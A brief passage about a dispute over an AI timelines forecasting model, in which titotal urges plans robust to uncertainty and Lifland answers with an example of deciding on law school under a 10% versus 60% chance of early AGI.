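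titotal drew a similar lesson from the failings of the timelines model, and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. The authors agreed, but argued that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon, and that nobody can avoid guessing how likely that is. Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before she graduates, she may reasonably still go. She doesn't need to know whether it will come in March 2027 to make that choice, but she does need some idea of whether the chance is nearer 10% or 60%.
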